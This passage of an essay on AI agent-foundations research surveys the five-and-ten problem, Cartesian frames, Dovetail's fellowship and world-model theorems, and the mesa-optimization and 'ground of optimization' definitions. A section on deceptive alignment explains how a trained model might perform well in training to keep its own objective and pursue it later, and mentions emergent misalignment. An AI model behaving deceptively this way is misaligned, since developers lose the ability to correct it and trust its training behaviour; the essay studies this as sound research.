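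The program can work through this argument too, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system of this kind can prove that a proof of a sentence would make the sentence true, it can prove the sentence itself. If □P means "P is provable", Löb's theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. P therefore has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5. More time doesn't help, because the program takes the $10 only if it runs out of time before finding the proof.

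Each step of the logic is valid, and the confusion is in how the program uses the result. The program has to work out what would happen if it took the $10, but "if I take the $10 I get nothing" is true only because it won't take the $10. "If I take the $10 I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Ordinary probability doesn't help, because calculating the expected payoff of an action with probability zero requires dividing zero by zero.

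A solution would have to give "if I took the $10" a meaning that still leads to the answer "$10" when the agent can prove it won't take the bill. Logical induction did not provide such a meaning. The agent would also have to work out this meaning for itself. An outsider can answer the question easily by imagining a different program in the same situation, but this requires first dividing the world into an agent and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work of solving the problem.

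"Embedded Agency" discusses several repairs that fail. In one, the program looks for any proof about both bills, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever bill comes out better. This works in such a simple world. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the program may find a misleading one first.

Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that almost always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning, and would keep turning left for no good reason.

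Another repair is to have the agent occasionally act at random and learn from the result. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of a person applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may fail to foresee a random, one-off theft, so the applicant might learn that stealing pays. But the interviewer would never hire a person who stole as a matter of policy.

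People manage to take the $10. They might think they would have to be blind to take the $5, an absurd but harmless prediction. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something that nobody yet understands. They don't expect a future AI system to pass up the $10. They use the problem because the confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount of money.

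A newcomer can therefore see why someone would choose this problem, and can test any proposed solution on a case with a known answer. Passing this test isn't enough, though, because a program that always takes the largest bill would pass without explaining anything.

People have tried to solve the problem on LessWrong. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent shouldn't judge an option by what it can infer from having chosen it. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* discusses another repair, in which the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. In that discussion, someone who had just searched the site's archive couldn't find a particularly good explanation of the problem or the repair to recommend, so a newcomer still needed help to learn a problem that experienced researchers had named.

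### Garrabrant's Cartesian frames

MIRI wrote in 2020 that the lack of a simple formalism for testing intuitions had often held up its progress. Garrabrant proposed one that year in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of ways the agent could choose to be, a set of ways its environment could be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each combination of the two. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is rainy or sunny.

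| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

By Garrabrant's definition, an agent controls a property of the world if the property is true in every column of one row and false in every column of another. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

An agent can observe a property if its choices can depend on that property. This means that for any two rows, the table must have a row that matches the first wherever the property is true and the second wherever it is false. This agent can't observe the rain, because no row represents "umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row and another for "umbrella only if it's sunny" would let the agent observe the rain.

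An agent therefore cannot both control and observe the same property. To control it, the agent would need one row that always makes the property true and another that always makes it false. To observe the property, it would also need a row that copies the "false" row wherever the property is true and the "true" row wherever it is false. That row would make the property false exactly where it was true, which is impossible. The trouble in the five-and-ten problem similarly starts when an agent bases its choice on a fact about that choice.

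The definitions have some odd consequences. If we add a third column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls even whether it carries an umbrella, because no row has an umbrella in every column. An agent with only one option also counts as observing everything, since it has no choices that could fail to depend on the facts. Garrabrant accepts this because "observe" here means only being able to base a choice on something, not being able to find it out.

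The theory doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. As a Cartesian frame, the problem is a table with one column and two rows, and the $10 row is clearly better. But the table has a $10 row because whoever drew it assumed the agent was free to take either bill. Emmy would still have to work out the table from inside the world. Garrabrant acknowledges that he takes the agent's free choice as his most basic building block, and that the theory covers what agents could do, not what they will or should do.

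The theory does let one vary and study the boundary between agent and world. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) give philosophers the example of a corporation, which one can treat as a single agent, as several departments or as many employees. They define precisely when one of these is a "subagent" of another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. It argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference used to judge it. If that is right, "Is this system an agent?" has no answer until somebody specifies a frame, so a newcomer who found the question on a list would need to restate it first.

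### Problems for newcomers at Dovetail

Dovetail, a small research group, is an example of newcomers working on named problems with a mentor. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, started it in September 2024 with an advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations*. Its problems come from its own agenda rather than straight from *Embedded Agency*, but many address the same questions. *Our research agenda* lists deconfusing researchers about AI as part of Dovetail's broad direction.

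Altair had far more problems in mind than one person could work on, and wanted to delegate some. According to Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), 14 people applied and three got places, joining a fourth fellow from an earlier project. Altair mostly let the fellows do the projects that interested them most. As a result, all four worked on different things and collaborated less, and their work was harder for Altair to follow. Altair later thought some of them would have been just as happy with a different project.

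In about 1,000 paid hours over roughly three months, the fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two that set out ideas they hadn't yet formalized. Altair didn't think any of this was a result worth a paper, and said the same of three years of Altair's own research. Just bringing people up to speed took about three months.

The explanations were probably a better first assignment than they sound. Altair finds that writing one shows people exactly where their understanding ends, which can also help newcomers tell their own confusion from one the whole field shares. One post in Dovetail's *Our Writings* explains the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People usually summarize it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is something like a thermostat.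 The post points out that people disagree about whether the paper shows this. Dovetail also proved a version of the theorem for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its surroundings.

Dovetail described its research problems more explicitly the next year, when it had a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised a ten-week fellowship that could be extended to a year, and listed example projects. Some were nearly ready for a mathematician to start on, such as extending a theorem about controlling a system from one time step to several. Others were much vaguer, such as making progress on formalizing the fragility of value, the idea that an AI system might produce a terrible future if its goals left out even a small part of what people care about.

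Dovetail called almost all the ideas "pre-mathematical", because the researcher would first have to find a suitable formalism for them. It also said that nobody is an expert in agent foundations, so it looked for mathematical maturity rather than expertise. Applicants discussed possible projects with Altair and Alfred Harwood, who ran the fellowship. They then spent six to ten paid hours writing a proposal, which they discussed with both men in an hour-long interview. Newcomers therefore had some say in the choice of project, but more experienced people examined that choice before work began.

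Researchers who choose a well-known problem risk having someone else solve it first. Harwood and Jeremy Gillen planned to try for a bounty on natural latents, a theory of which concepts different minds should share. Just before they started, the people who had offered the bounty published a proof.

By early 2026 the new group was producing more. Talks Dovetail scheduled that winter covered the structure of robust policies, world models, and whether rewards can express every goal. One presented a solution to a problem very similar to one in the 2025 advertisement.

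### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

The problem came from a theorem by Richens and colleagues in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have a model.

Their method is to give the agent goals and observe its choices. Suppose a door opens with probability p each time the agent pushes it, and a researcher wants to learn p from the agent. The researcher offers the agent two ways to succeed. If it first presses a red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 tries. If it first presses a green button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. If p is 0.7, a capable agent presses green when k is 60 and red when k is 80. By varying k, the researcher finds that the agent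 switches at around 70 and concludes that p is about 0.7. Doing this for every action in every situation reveals how the whole environment works.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its chance of success on every goal with a chain of up to n subgoals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the estimate of p is off by at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, if p is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent they had trained, and they recovered an accurate model from it even though it failed completely at some goals. An agent that only aims for the next step doesn't need a model.

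The theorem's weak point is that the agent must handle so many goals. The number grows doubly exponentially with n, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. In its advertisement, Dovetail asked for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result.

Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025 and had an answer within about three months. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires only goals that combine two subgoals. The number of such goals grows exponentially, not doubly exponentially, and the estimate improves faster as n increases. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random.

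The result for random agents requires δ to be below one half, and the door example shows why. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would succeed half the time, whatever p was. Its chance of success would always be at least half the best possible, so it could meet a looser requirement without knowing anything about the door. When δ is below one half, an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly.

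This is the best evidence so far that a list can help someone new to a group. Cifuentes took up a problem close to one that others had stated, and anyone who knows the mathematics can check the answer. But the work depended on earlier choices. Richens and colleagues had found a precise version of an old intuition, and Dovetail had noticed the weakest assumption in that version.

Both theorems are also about agents like Alexei. They treat the agent as a rule for choosing actions and the environment as something separate, with fixed probabilities. Other recent work deals more directly with agents like Emmy. People had usually assumed that AIXI would fail if it were simply made to predict its own actions along with everything else, but nobody seems to have analysed this in detail before *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which found some positive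 results as well as negative ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own behaviour as part of the environment. They can therefore reason that similar agents will behave similarly, although part of the analysis assumes that the truth is among their hypotheses.

### Whether the lists are confused too

A list is most useful to someone who doesn't yet know the field. The researchers who compiled it have already checked that a puzzle isn't just a gap in the reader's education, and they usually explain why the obvious answers fail. Other people also know the problem well enough to judge an attempt. Altair's first fellows needed about three months before they could do much research. If they'd also needed to find their own problems, they would probably have produced little by the end.

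But Demski and Garrabrant believe that people think about agency with "the wrong basic concepts." If so, the names on their list may be wrong too, since they had to use today's concepts to write it. The grouping isn't settled either, as MIRI had sorted its older topics under these headings only earlier in 2018, and some of the sorting is debatable. For example, an "ontological crisis" occurs when an agent discovers that it has defined its goals in terms of things that don't exist. Demski and Garrabrant list this under embedded world-models, but it could happen just as easily to Alexei.

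"Embedded Agency" also considers whether the five-and-ten problem has a correct answer, since the agent may be inventing what would happen if it took the other bill, rather than discovering a fact about the world. The paper replies that this wouldn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents still make decisions somehow. That seems right, but a newcomer who spent a year looking for the correct meaning of "if I took the $10" could have been asking the wrong question.

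"World model" has the same difficulty, even though there are now theorems about it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous". Some people use it for a program that generates video, and others for anything that predicts the results of actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that one can interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment, but this interpretation isn't required, and a simpler one may make more sense.

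The size of a model can depend on whether it has to cover actions that the agent will never take. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives the example of a controller that never repeats a certain action for long. A model needs infinitely many states to predict what would happen if the controller did, but only six if it covers just what the controller might actually do. The five-and-ten problem involves the same confusion under a different name.

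It makes sense for a newcomer to start with a named problem but treat its wording as provisional. Cifuentes seems to be doing this, having extended the existing theorem while also wanting a more general definition of a world model.

### When AI can prove the theorems

AI systems can now prove many well-posed theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This changes which problems a newcomer should choose. In his first year running the fellowship, Altair tried to hire contractors to write proofs of the good regulator theorem and a related result in Lean, but gave up because it would have cost far too much. By 2026 Claude could do this kind of work quickly, as it did for logical inductors.

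The most clearly stated problems on a list like Dovetail's used to be the safest for a newcomer, but they are now the ones an AI system is most likely to solve first. The people who posed Harwood and Gillen's problem solved it before the pair did, and today anybody with access to a good model could do the same to a newcomer. Such problems may still be worth doing as practice, much as students prove theorems already in their textbook.

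Newcomers can also use these systems to test their own ideas. Someone who proposes a definition of a world model could ask an AI system whether a lookup table satisfies it, or whether it implies a theorem like Cifuentes's. They might learn within a day that the definition is empty or contradictory, which could previously have taken months. Kahneman and Klein thought people need this kind of fast feedback to develop good intuition.

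Someone still has to judge whether a definition captures the original confusion. Dovetail asked for a "more plausible" set of goals. An AI system could prove what follows from any set a researcher suggests, but whether the goals are plausible depends on what one thinks real agents are like. AI systems may learn to make such judgments well, but people would then have to decide whether to trust those judgments without a proof to check.

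The five-and-ten problem is a good example of a problem that better theorem-proving can't solve. The program takes the $5 because of a misleading proof, which a faster prover would only find sooner. To take the $10 for the right reason, the program needs to prove a different sentence, and nobody has yet worked out what that sentence should be.

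## Two attempts to define optimization, 2019–2020

Nate Soares admitted in 2018 that he had to be careful to avoid talking nonsense when he explained "optimization". Two new definitions appeared within two years, mostly from people outside MIRI's senior staff. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) when a trained AI system is itself an optimizer, and what it would then optimize for. Flint wanted a definition in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) that would cover a computer program, a team of builders and a growing tree.

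These two attempts are the best candidates for examples of newcomers resolving a confusion that MIRI cared about. How strong they are as evidence depends on how new their authors were and how much help they had.

### How new the authors were

Evan Hubinger was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science. He had written a programming language, Coconut, and had software internships at several technology companies. He met MIRI staff at an effective altruism conference, and they invited him to a programming internship. During the internship, he attended the AI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality ran this free 18-day program to help people make progress on alignment, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* (2018).

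In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger recalled that people at the program were talking about "optimization daemons", their name for the worry that developers might train a system for one objective and get one that was trying to do something else. He and some other participants decided to investigate it.

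According to his résumé, Hubinger came up with the idea for the paper and organized the research group during a MIRI internship in the summer of 2017, but the résumé also lists a Google internship for the same months. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, lists him among MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns in August 2018 (CHAI 2018), so the work probably began in the summer of 2018. He had taken courses in machine learning and neural networks and had trained a network to find its way to a house in Minecraft, but his résumé lists no earlier research on alignment theory. He graduated in May 2019, a month before the paper came out.

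At least two of his co-authors were also near the start of their careers. Joar Skalse received a doctorate six years later, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*, and the publication index *Vladimir Mikulik* lists nothing by Mikulik before 2019. Chris van Merwijk's level of experience is less clear. The fifth author, Scott Garrabrant, had already led the work on logical induction. A version of the paper on the Alignment Forum credits the other four with equal contributions, which suggests that the less experienced authors did most of the work.

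MIRI paid for the research, and Hubinger and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, Abram Demski, Rohin Shah and about a dozen others for comments on drafts. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already raised the question under the name "optimization daemons", which they credit to him. They contributed definitions to replace that suggestive name.

Alex Flint worked more independently. OAK, a monastic community in the Berkeley hills, supported the essay, and he says the writing was inseparable from the community's sitting, chanting and cooking. He thanks no adviser at MIRI, though he says Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency strongly inspired him. He is a better example of an outsider than of a newcomer, because he knew the alignment literature well enough to compare his definition with several others, though he doesn't say how long he had studied the field.

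### A system trained for a goal need not pursue it

In machine learning, developers choose an objective, and a learning algorithm searches for a system that does well on it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system *is optimized for* from what it *optimizes*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

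A learning algorithm such as gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of a network. The network it produces may also be an optimizer. For example, a network that solves mazes is an optimizer if it compares possible paths and picks the best, but not if it only follows learned rules of thumb about when to turn left or right. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the **base optimizer** and a learned network that is itself an optimizer a **mesa-optimizer**. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer works one level below another optimizer, while a meta-optimizer works one level above.

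The base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer each have their own objective. Developers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that worked well in the training environment. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the developers want.

Suppose developers reward a system for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective that rewards reaching something red gives the same scores in every training maze. The developers then put the system in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It may go to a blue door, or navigate just as skilfully to a red object. In the second case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze,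 but the intended goal has not.

This removes a confusion that Hubinger calls the "does-the-right-thing abstraction". Training picks a model because it scored well, so people tend to think of the model as trying to score well, when all they know is that it did well on the training examples. Soares had complained that such results sound obvious once stated, and this one does. Yudkowsky and others had already made the point about evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making them care about it. The new terms let people make the point about any trained network without comparing it to living things.

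Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to get rid of the word "daemon". They thought it might mislead people because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the thing sound like a person. It could also suggest a little agent that had sprung up inside the network, whereas a mesa-optimizer is simply the whole network, running a certain kind of algorithm. (Demski and Garrabrant discuss the same danger under the heading of subsystem alignment.)

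MIRI's senior staff saw the work's value early. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) described its other recent public results on agent foundations as relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers, including this one. A year later, MIRI recommended this paper as an introduction to the field, and a team of junior researchers whom Soares later mentored hoped to write a comparable one.

### Why look inside the system?

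One could instead define an optimizer by its effects, but that definition might include a bottle cap, which produces the very particular outcome of keeping water in a bottle. The example came from Daniel Filan, a researcher at CHAI who, according to CHAI (2018), attended the same summer program. Hubinger and colleagues answer that the cap doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible tools and found one that holds water in.

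Filan pressed Hubinger on this choice in a 2021 episode of his podcast, AXRP, because a definition based on behaviour seemed easier to use. Gradient descent selects networks mostly by their behaviour, and researchers could say little about how networks work inside. Hubinger replied that researchers can't tell the important cases apart by behaviour in training. For example, two networks may behave identically on every training maze even though one is heading for the exit and the other for a green arrow that always marked it. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the training process, which are its tendencies to favour some kinds of network, such as simpler ones. These biases act on a network's internals, so researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

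Filan also asked why developers couldn't just train a system on the situations it would meet in use. Hubinger answered that something always changes, even if only the date. Developers can keep training a system after releasing it, but it still has to respond to each new situation before they can correct the response. Correcting it afterward is enough for most mistakes, but not for one that nobody can recover from.

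The definition may leave out dangerous systems, since a network with no explicit search might still steer events towards a bad outcome through a large collection of learned habits. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. In 2021 Hubinger still expected advanced models to use search, but was less sure how coherent their objectives would be.

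### The argument about deception

The paper's most alarming claim concerns **deceptive alignment**. A mesa-optimizer might understand that developers are training it for an objective it doesn't share. It would then have a reason to do well in training, so that training wouldn't change its own objective and it could pursue that objective later.

On the podcast, Hubinger argued for expecting this with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. In it, God selects people by how well they follow the Bible. Jesus would pass because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther would pass because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal would pass because he knows God is selecting people and wants to be selected. Only one set of values makes someone like Jesus, and few make someone like Luther, but almost any values are compatible with being like Pascal, so there are many more possible Pascals.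 Likewise, most networks that would pass training might be deceptive.

Counting possibilities doesn't show which one training will find, and Hubinger offered the count only as a "very naive" starting point. Filan found an earlier step the least plausible. Training scores what a network has already done, so it is hard to see how it could produce a network whose goals extend beyond its next adjustment. Hubinger replied that a system trained to collect red things might later learn that there are more red things elsewhere. Nothing in training would have limited its goal to the nearby ones, so by default the goal would probably include the others too. He called this argument "very hand-wavy" and said the question was wide open.

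He also said in 2021 that nobody had good empirical examples. Researchers had seen machine learning systems fail, but couldn't tell whether the systems contained an optimizer or what its objective was. Even so, he guessed that most of the existential risk from AI came from inner alignment failures, and most of those from deception.

The paper's distinction between the two objectives needs no experiment to support it, because the red doors example shows that they can differ. A newcomer could have checked this in an afternoon. But the paper's forecast that training will often produce deceptive optimizers depends on facts about neural networks that no one knew in 2019, so reading alone could not have settled it.

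### Flint's definition

Flint starts from a different confusion. In computer science, an optimization algorithm finds the highest or lowest value of a function. Engineers also talk about optimizing a factory, and a team building a house seems to be doing something similar. Flint asks what these have in common. John Maxwell, commenting on MIRI's 2018 announcement, had doubted that the two senses of the word had much in common, but Flint thinks they are closely connected.

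His definition describes a whole physical system, without first separating an optimizer from the thing it optimizes. An **optimizing system** tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set, the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Suppose a building crew is sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. From a great many starting arrangements, the chamber ends up containing the house in the blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a wall, the crew rebuilds it. But if the intruder scrambles everything so thoroughly that no builders are left, the chamber has left its basin and there will be no house.

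Some optimizing systems are stronger than others. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak one, because a fence would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system recover from far more kinds of interference. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing a few bits of the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint calls the possibility of redirecting the system in this way retargetability, and suggests that it may be related to what people mean by an agent.

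### A worked example

Flint illustrates the definition with a program that finds the square root of two, and his example is easy to follow by hand. The program looks for the lowest value of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function at x is 4x(x² − 2). At each step, gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from x. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is:

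new x = x − 0.1 × 4x(x² − 2)

The starting value is x = 1, where the slope is −4, so the next value is 1.4. The next three values are 1.422, 1.409 and 1.417. The values alternate above and below the answer, with a smaller error each time, and settle near 1.414.

Now suppose someone changes x to 1.2 while the program is running. The next values are 1.469, 1.376, 1.435 and 1.401, and the program again settles near 1.414. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites an important variable in a web server, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page.

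But the basin has an edge, which for this step size lies at the square root of 7, about 2.65. From x = 3, the program jumps to −5.4, then to about 53, then to about −60,000, and keeps getting further away, because the slope at 3 is so steep that each step overshoots by more than the one before. Inside the edge, the program can still end up at the function's other lowest point, −1.414, as it does from x = 2.5 after first going to −1.75.

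Flint says that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever", but this is wrong even for the much smaller step size he uses, 0.001. If x starts at 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero. Starting at −1 leads to −1.414, and any start beyond about 22.4 in either direction diverges. The mistake doesn't affect the definition, which only requires the basin to be larger than the target. But runs that start near 1 don't reveal the edge of the basin, and Flint, who wrote the definition, missed it in a program of a few lines.

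### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to the same cases, the two definitions often give different answers.

| System | Optimizer, for Hubinger and colleagues? | Optimizing system, for Flint? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap keeping water in | No, it doesn't search | No, the water just stays where it is |
| Ball rolling into a valley | No, it doesn't search | Yes, a weak one |
| Growing tree | No, it follows rules of thumb that evolution selected | Yes, a strong one |
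| Network that classifies images | Not in general | No |
| Computer running gradient descent | Yes | Yes |

Flint's own reply to the bottle cap example is that the target set and the basin are the same: both contain every arrangement with the water inside the bottle. The water therefore never moves from a larger set to a smaller one, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

Filan had also asked whether the liver is an optimizer for money. Some definitions would make it one, because a person couldn't work to make money without a liver. Flint refuses to answer yes or no. He says a person in an economy is an optimizing system and the liver is a necessary part of it, but the system needn't have a separate part that does the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This is deconfusion in MIRI's sense, since the question goes away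 once someone has described the situation properly.

Flint is less convincing on other cases. He says billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging a moving ball changes where they all come to rest. But "all the balls at rest" is also a set of configurations. It is tiny compared with all the ways the balls could be moving, and the balls end up in it however often somebody nudges one. So whether the balls count as an optimizing system depends on which target an observer has in mind, and Flint gives no rule for choosing one. He is also inconsistent about satellites. He says a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but later uses it as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop within its target set.

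A critical review on the essay's page also objects that the definition isn't new, since mathematicians who study dynamical systems already call such a target an attractor. The reviewer argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant too. In the worked example, changing x to 1.2 halfway through is no different from starting at 1.2, so any system that has a basin will recover from disturbances within it. Flint had already acknowledged the connection with attractors. He mainly adds the claim that this is what people should mean by optimization, along with the cases he uses to support it.

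The more damaging objection is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Pandemics and runaway climate change also move steadily towards a particular outcome, so "optimization risk" in Flint's sense would put them in the same category as AI, though these dangers call for very different solutions.

Flint has a partial answer to the reviewer, because he says that goal-directed agents are only a subset of optimizing systems. But he also hoped that starting from optimizing systems would help people avoid the puzzles of embedded agency, and the reviewer seems to be right about those puzzles. The program in the five-and-ten problem has to work out what would happen if it took the other bill, and it can't do that just from knowing that it and its world form an optimizing system.

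The two definitions suit different questions. Predicting whether a trained network will go for red objects instead of doors requires knowing about its internal objective, and attractors are little help. Flint's definition may be more useful for predicting whether a company or economy will drift back to the same outcome after people intervene, since there may be no single place where the search happens.

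### What became of the two ideas

In 2020 Hubinger published a post revising the paper's terminology. In a later interview with The Inside View, he divided the problem into outer alignment and "objective robustness", which is whether a system keeps to its objective across different situations. Unlike the original definition, objective robustness applies to a system even if no one can find a search inside it.

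Theorists have found it hard to build on the 2019 definition. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) says that researchers had little or no idea when mesa-optimizers would arise and no formal tools for finding out. Someone had suggested that a mesa-optimizer must always be more complicated than a network that only predicts, because it also needs a world model and other machinery. According to the post, nobody knew how to prove this, and a proof would mean there was no inner alignment problem. One commenter on the post would restrict "inner alignment" to cases where something manipulates a system's imperfect internal search. On this view, other apparent examples, presumably including the red doors, are ordinary failures to generalize or to specify the right objective.

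Experimental support for the concepts is mixed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organization FAR.AI, worked on understanding the goals of learned optimizers. One resulting paper describes the mechanism by which a neural network plans its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Researchers can now study planning inside at least one trained network, which is the sort of observation Hubinger said was missing in 2021. But this is a narrow case, and applying the 2019 definition fully would also require finding the objective the network uses to choose between plans.

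Hubinger and colleagues' warning that developers may get something they did not train for has fared better than their definition of an optimizer. In "Emergent Misalignment", Owain Evans and others found that further training on a narrow task can make a language model misaligned in a broad range of other situations. This supports the warning but not the definition, because the misalignment can be observed in the model's behaviour without locating a search inside it.

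Flint's essay has mostly influenced other theoretical work. A forum post on the thermodynamics of algorithms linked to *The Ground of Optimization* in December 2025, and one on corrigibility did so in May 2026. These links show that people find the essay useful, but not that it is right. Others have looked for a more general definition. *Order-theoretic optimization* bases one on order theory, which Soares had also mentioned when describing MIRI's private research. It gives deconfusion as one reason for this generality, since a more general statement often has fewer components. The hope is to prove theorems that apply to many AI systems. Neither this approach nor Flint's has yet given developers a standard test for optimization in a trained network.

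### Why people new to the field could find these problems

Hubinger's group knew what worried experienced researchers because people at the summer program were already talking about it. They could also tell that the existing language was poor. "Daemon" was a metaphor, and anyone explaining it to a machine learning researcher would soon have to say what exactly was inside the network. Senior people considered the problem important but had left its basic terms vague. Newcomers looking for a similar problem could listen for a word that researchers rely on in serious arguments but define only by analogy.

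The problems also came with easy tests. Anybody can check whether a proposed definition counts a bottle cap, a liver or a tree as an optimizer, and a bad definition may fail within a minute. Leonard Savage's unknown digits of π provided a similar test for logical uncertainty, but the bottle cap test requires no mathematics. Flint's case shows how useful such tests can be to someone working without a mentor, because he could check his ideas against Filan's published objections. Passing the bottle cap test isn't enough, since both definitions pass it but classify the tree differently.

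Researchers mostly lacked vocabulary for the problem. Hubinger and colleagues set out to define many terms and ended their paper with a glossary. The paper has hardly any proofs and no experiments, so they didn't need years of specialist training to write it. Logical induction also began with a puzzle that an outsider could understand, but resolving it required a difficult theorem.

Hubinger may even have benefited from not sharing the outlook of MIRI's senior staff, who at the time put their greatest hopes in foundations for AI that would avoid gradient descent. He preferred to assume that developers would scale up existing machine learning, and he had trained networks himself. This made it natural to ask what gradient descent selects for, and it connected the question to systems people were building, a connection Daniel Dewey had found missing from most of MIRI's theory.

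None of this made success likely for any particular newcomer. On 10 July 2018, everyone at the summer program had a full day to write up ideas. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 resulting posts. In one, Skalse described how two agents with identical source code can optimize different things. The others covered topics such as probability, counterfactuals and the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how someone with no memory of previous awakenings should assign probabilities. Many newcomers had access to the same mentors, and most chose different questions.

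## Attempts to write deconfusion down as a method

Hubinger's group and Flint found good problems without a written method for deconfusion. Having one would make newcomers less dependent on luck and on knowing the right people. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, made a detailed attempt to write one in June 2021.

Shimi had a personal reason to want a clearer account. Nearly all his doctoral papers lacked the new algorithms and impossibility proofs that his field expects. He had worked out how an existing abstract description of distributed computing, in which many computers work together, related to the models most researchers used, and what the abstraction lost. His advisers were interested, but neither they, the reviewers nor Shimi himself knew what to do with the work. He later decided that it had been deconfusion.

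He had read Soares's 2018 post several times without making this connection, because he took "deconfusion" to mean either fundamental research or clear explanation of other people's ideas. So even someone who was already doing deconfusion didn't recognize it from Soares's definition.

### Shimi's account

Shimi describes deconfusion as dissolving a confusion by reducing an idea to better-understood ones, "with an application in mind". By an application he means any reason for wanting to clarify the idea, including curiosity. According to the wiki page on agent foundations, people often contrast deconfusion research with research on practical uses. Shimi thinks researchers can tell from the application which version of an idea to look for.

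Confused people often can't say what confuses them, so Shimi lists some signs. They may contradict themselves about an idea. Soares later taught junior researchers to start from something similar, two intuitions in tension. They may switch between meanings of a word without noticing, as John Maxwell suspected MIRI of doing with "optimization". They may have too many intuitions to find a common core, or intuitions about only a few of the cases the idea should cover. Two people may argue for hours without finding where they disagree. Sometimes the available words seem wrong.

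A beginner could look for most of these signs in old forum discussions. But Shimi excludes confusion that a good textbook would cure, like Soares's confusion about infinity when he was ten, and the signs don't distinguish it from the kind Shimi means.

Shimi then describes three things a researcher might produce. A **handle** is the finished explanation of an idea in clearer terms. It can be a mathematical definition, a list of examples, or a story about how an AI system might fail. Shimi says anyone with some practice can write a formal definition, but it is much harder to show that the definition captures the idea and that the same argument wouldn't support a different definition.

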